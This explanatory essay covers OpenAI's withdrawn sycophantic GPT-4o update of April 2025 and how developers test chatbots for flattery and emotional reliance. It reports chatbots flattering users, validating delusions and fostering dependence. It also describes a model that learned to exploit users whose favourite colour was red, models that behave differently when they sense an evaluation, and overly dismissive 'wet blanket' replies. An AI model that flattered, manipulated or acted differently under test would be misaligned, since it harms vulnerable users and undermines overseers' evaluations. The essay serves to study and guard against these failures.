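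Current and former employees told The New York Times, for a November 2025 investigation that Khaleej Times republished, that OpenAI engineers had made many candidate versions and A/B tested a handful. Users preferred the replies of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH went too far in prolonging conversations and validating users. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

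OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained about its absurd praise. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began rolling back the release, which took about a day.

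The accounts differ on how much user feedback was to blame. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Employees told the Times much the same. The longer explanation, published on May 2, lists the thumbs reward among several changes that may have contributed. Neither explanation reports training a version with all the other changes but without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much the reward mattered.

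OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also counted among the overly sycophantic updates. It kept GG because that version had improved at mathematics, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, some of them lasting weeks or months. HH, the version OpenAI withdrew, was the default for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of the time those longer crises lasted.

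### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even subtle updates. In its first explanation, OpenAI also said it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That would help against flattery that people soon tire of, but not when users become dependent on a chatbot and remain satisfied with it.

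GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusions. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists drops in sycophancy of 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These figures also came from an A/B test, but it counted sycophantic replies instead of users who approved.

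Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with people, and circulated a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company under pressure to grow may find it hard to give a sycophancy score more weight than a rise in usage.

In June 2026, 42 attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states sued in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states allege OpenAI tested its models too little and used sycophancy to increase engagement and build dependency. OpenAI's accounts support the first allegation, at least for sycophancy testing in April 2025, but describe the flattery as unintended.

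### Why the A/B test agreed with the training

Users' approval of a chatbot is the sum of its real benefit to them and any inflation caused by flattery, false beliefs or attachment. Training on ratings raises this sum, and an A/B test scored by approval measures the same sum. If a new version lowers the real benefit by 2 points and raises the inflation by 5, approval rises by 3 points in training and again in the test. The test result doesn't confirm that the new version is better for users, because it contains the same error as the training ratings.

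The test can also introduce the error. Suppose a developer removes all user feedback from training, makes five versions that are equally useful but differ in how much they flatter, and releases the one users like best. The developer has then selected for flattery, much as training on user feedback would have. OpenAI chose HH partly in this way, so leaving out the thumbs reward might not have been enough to prevent the problem.

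A/B tests are still useful for finding faults that users notice. In a live test, Meta's social chatbot project found that a version its reward model had favoured engaged people less. Random assignment is also still the best way to show that a version caused a difference. The weakness is the score used to compare versions, which the developer can change while keeping the experiment.

The public criticized HH even though people in the A/B test had liked it. The loudest critics may have been unlike the average user. People may also enjoy each compliment but object once they notice how often the compliments come, or see strangers receiving the same ones. If so, asking testers about the chatbot's manner over a whole week would have warned OpenAI better than counting their thumbs-ups.

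### How developers test for sycophancy and reliance now

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes the early reliance test, in which an AI model checked replies for content that OpenAI's policies on unhealthy attachment disallow. Later tests also simulate the user. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), simulated users press the model in long conversations that adapt to its replies, and a reply can fail at any point. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The cases are deliberately hard, so the failure rates don't estimate how often ordinary users get failing replies.

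OpenAI reports the share of replies that comply with its policies, which can make long conversations look safer than they are. If 1% of replies violate the policies and the violations are independent, about 40% of 50-reply conversations contain at least one violation. Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. In the tests for Claude Fable 5.1, policy experts specified each synthetic user's persona, objectives and tactics, and another Claude model wrote that user's messages. Each type of risk had its own grading rubric.

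Developers can still use user feedback to choose test cases. Anthropic replays conversations that people have shared through its feedback button to see whether a new model corrects course after an older one has gone wrong. OpenAI reuses conversations in which users reported a factual error and checks whether the new model repeats it. The user's approval doesn't decide whether the new model passes either test. However, cases from a feedback button will underrepresent people who never suspected a problem.

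None of these tests repeats the mistake of April 2025, but they have other gaps. A rule against fostering dependence applies to what the chatbot writes, but a user may become dependent on a chatbot just because it is patient and always available. Outside researchers found in 2025 that GPT-5 handled crises much better than GPT-4o. But a Stanford team found that it missed harmful patterns over longer conversations, and an MIT lab found that it responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

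Models can also recognise tests. Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. For the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three recent models. cheema (2026), who reports the 43% figure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If a model treats a simulated manic user kindly because it suspects a test, it may treat a real one differently.

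Efforts to remove flattery can go too far. Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than its predecessor but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, Anthropic's term for replies that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer that measures only sycophancy would count a dismissive answer to a frightened person as an improvement.

### Tests that do not rely on the user's approval

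Standard benchmarks missed the targeted manipulation in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, largely because the benchmarks left out the cues that triggered it. A developer can include those cues in a paired test, which presents each request twice, once with signs that the user is vulnerable and once without. A judge who can't see those signs then assesses both replies for harm. Suppose that among 500 pairs, 18 contain a harmful reply only to the vulnerable user and 4 only to the other user. If vulnerability made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 times in 1,000.

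The judge should look for harm and ignore harmless differences between replies, because a good chatbot ought to answer a suicidal person more gently. But hiding the signs of vulnerability from the judge can also hide the harm. Suggesting a glass of wine is harmless to most people but dangerous to someone who has just stopped drinking, so a second judge has to read each reply in context. The test also covers only the cues its designers think of, and they could easily miss one like favourite colour. In one of the earlier experiments, the model had learned to exploit people whose favourite colour was red.

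A developer can look for cues that nobody thought of by running the finished model on the conversations that supplied its training feedback, since they contain any cue the model learned to exploit there. The developer can regenerate each reply with the old and new models and read the cases where the predicted rating rose most. It should also read a random sample, because harm may have spread to replies whose ratings hardly changed. If the model exploits users in 0.1% of conversations, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. Someone still has to recognise it, and AI judges have often missed subtle steering. The developer must also keep and read personal conversations, and the method won't show what the model does in situations that arise only after release.

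The developer can also ask people who took no part in the conversations to rate them. These outsiders should see any facts that the chatbot concealed from the user. They may still lack other knowledge the user has, so a single outside rating is weak evidence that the user was wrong. Comparing versions reduces this problem. Suppose users approve of 70% of the old version's conversations and 76% of the new one's, while outsiders approve of 68% and 64%. The gap between users and outsiders has widened from 2 points to 12. If outsiders' ignorance of context affects both versions about equally, it can't explain the extra 10 points. This comparison would miss flattery that raises outsiders' ratings as much as users' ratings.

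#### Slower tests

Some harms take months to develop, and a developer can study these only in people who already use the product. It can keep a small random group on an older version for six months or more, then compare their loneliness, time with other people and later regret with those of users on newer versions. Without such a group, the developer can miss gradual changes. If it investigates only when sycophantic replies rise by 2 percentage points in one release, ten releases that each add 1 point will raise the rate by 10 points without triggering an investigation. Using the latest version as the baseline is also risky because that version may already be too flattering, as was the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored.

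Long-running groups leave some users on an older version that lacks recent improvements, including safety fixes, so the developer needs to apply urgent fixes to both versions. The results also come too late to inform the release under test, although they can show whether the quicker tests would have given the right answer.

The same experiment can include a break from the chatbot. After a month with their assigned versions, participants stop using the chatbot for two weeks and then rate some of their own conversations again. If the average rating falls from 4.2 to 3.3 for the new version but only from 4.0 to 3.8 for the old one, the new version's appeal depended more on the state people were in while they used it. Finding no difference would be weak evidence of safety, because a break does not correct a lasting delusion and people who can't bear to stop would not volunteer.

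### How a harm to 2% of users disappears

All of these results can look good on average while a small group suffers. The rule of thumb for randomised tests, about 16/d² people in each group, gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose a new version lowers well-being by half a standard deviation among the 2% of users who are vulnerable, and has no effect on anyone else. The average falls by 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 standard deviations, and

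people needed per group to detect the fall in the average = 16 / 0.01² = 160,000.

If the developer compares only vulnerable users with each other, it looks for the full difference of 0.5:

vulnerable people needed per group = 16 / 0.5² = 64.

Because 2% of users are vulnerable, a test needs about 3,200 users per group to include 64 vulnerable ones. Analyzing that subgroup separately takes a fiftieth as many people as analyzing the average across all users.

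This assumes that the developer can identify vulnerable users perfectly. Suppose instead that it uses a classifier that flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The classifier flags 6.7% of users, of whom about 27% are vulnerable, so the expected difference among flagged people shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.13. The developer needs about 890 flagged people in each group, which means enrolling about 13,200 users per group. That is four times as many users as with perfect identification, but still a twelfth of 160,000.

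A larger test may not reveal harm to vulnerable users if it measures only the average. Suppose a new version lowers well-being by 0.5 standard deviations for the 2% of users who are vulnerable and raises it by 0.02 for the other 98%. The average change is 0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 0.5, or about +0.01, and adding participants would only make the developer more certain of that rise.

The developer has to define the vulnerable group from information collected before the test. If it classifies people by their later messages, the new version can change who belongs to the group. The developer should separately check whether more people become vulnerable under the new version, since someone who was well at the start may become unwell during the test. It should also choose the subgroups in advance. If it tests 20 subgroups at the 5% significance level and there are no real effects, an average of one will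 still appear significant. A common correction for 20 comparisons raises the required sample size from 64 to about 120 people per group.

For the rarest harms, a live test may be unacceptable even when it is feasible. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A live test would need about 150,000 people per group to detect a rise to 0.10%. That is a small fraction of ChatGPT's users, but if the rise were real, about 45 additional people in the group with the new version would show such signs. So tests with paired and simulated conversations should come first, and the live test should stop early if harm appears.

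### A rule for blocking a release

A developer under commercial pressure will find it easier to respect a warning if it decided in advance what would count as one. It could adopt a rule that it will not release a model, however much users like it, if any of the following is true:

1. In paired conversations, the model gives harmful replies more often to the vulnerable user than to the other one.
2. In long simulated or replayed conversations, it supports delusions, discourages treatment or encourages isolation more often than a fixed earlier version that the developer considers safe.
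3. Reviewers who know the relevant facts find that training has made deceptive or harmful replies more likely in the conversations that supplied the feedback.
4. Users approve of it more than of the current version, while informed outsiders approve of it less.
5. In a limited trial, vulnerable users end up worse off by more than a margin set beforehand, or the trial is too small to rule this out.
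6. Experienced testers report a serious problem that no existing test measures, and nobody has yet investigated it.

The fifth condition prevents a developer from passing by running a weak test. With 64 vulnerable people in each group, finding no difference at all would still be compatible with a harm of about 0.35 standard deviations. Ruling out a harm of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,240 vulnerable people per group, or about 62,000 users. The sixth condition would have stopped HH, at least until someone had measured its sycophancy.

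There is a good case against blocking a release over a single failed test. If a developer runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, this rule will block about 40% of harmless models. Delaying a better model also harms people who must keep using one that gives worse medical advice or recognises fewer suicidal users. GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o but safer for people in crisis, who would have been left with GPT-4o if a single failed test had blocked the release.

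The rule also focuses on the harms of pleasing people. A chatbot could meet most of the rule's conditions by being distant with anyone who seems upset, and some lonely users would then lose help they valued for good reasons. Blocking the release may not protect those users if they move to a less careful company's product. The sixth condition also gives testers considerable power to delay products based on their own taste, although a developer can limit this power by requiring a prompt investigation and a written decision.

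These objections are better reasons to change the rule than to abandon it. A developer can repeat a failed test on new conversations before letting the result block a release, and can also block a release for dismissive replies to people in distress. It can release a model that fails if the one already in use fails more seriously, provided that it records the failure and keeps the fixed earlier version as its baseline. Emergency repairs also need an exception, since OpenAI could not have run a month-long trial before withdrawing HH.

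The fifth condition is the hardest to justify requiring for every release. A trial long enough to reveal dependence would take months, while companies now update some models within weeks or even hours. Small developers may never have 62,000 users to enrol. For small developers and minor updates, it is more reasonable to require the offline tests before release and run the long comparison afterwards on a limited share of users, with the power to withdraw the model. Some slow-developing harms would then reach people before anyone detected them, so the developer should not describe the early users' approval as evidence that the model is safe.
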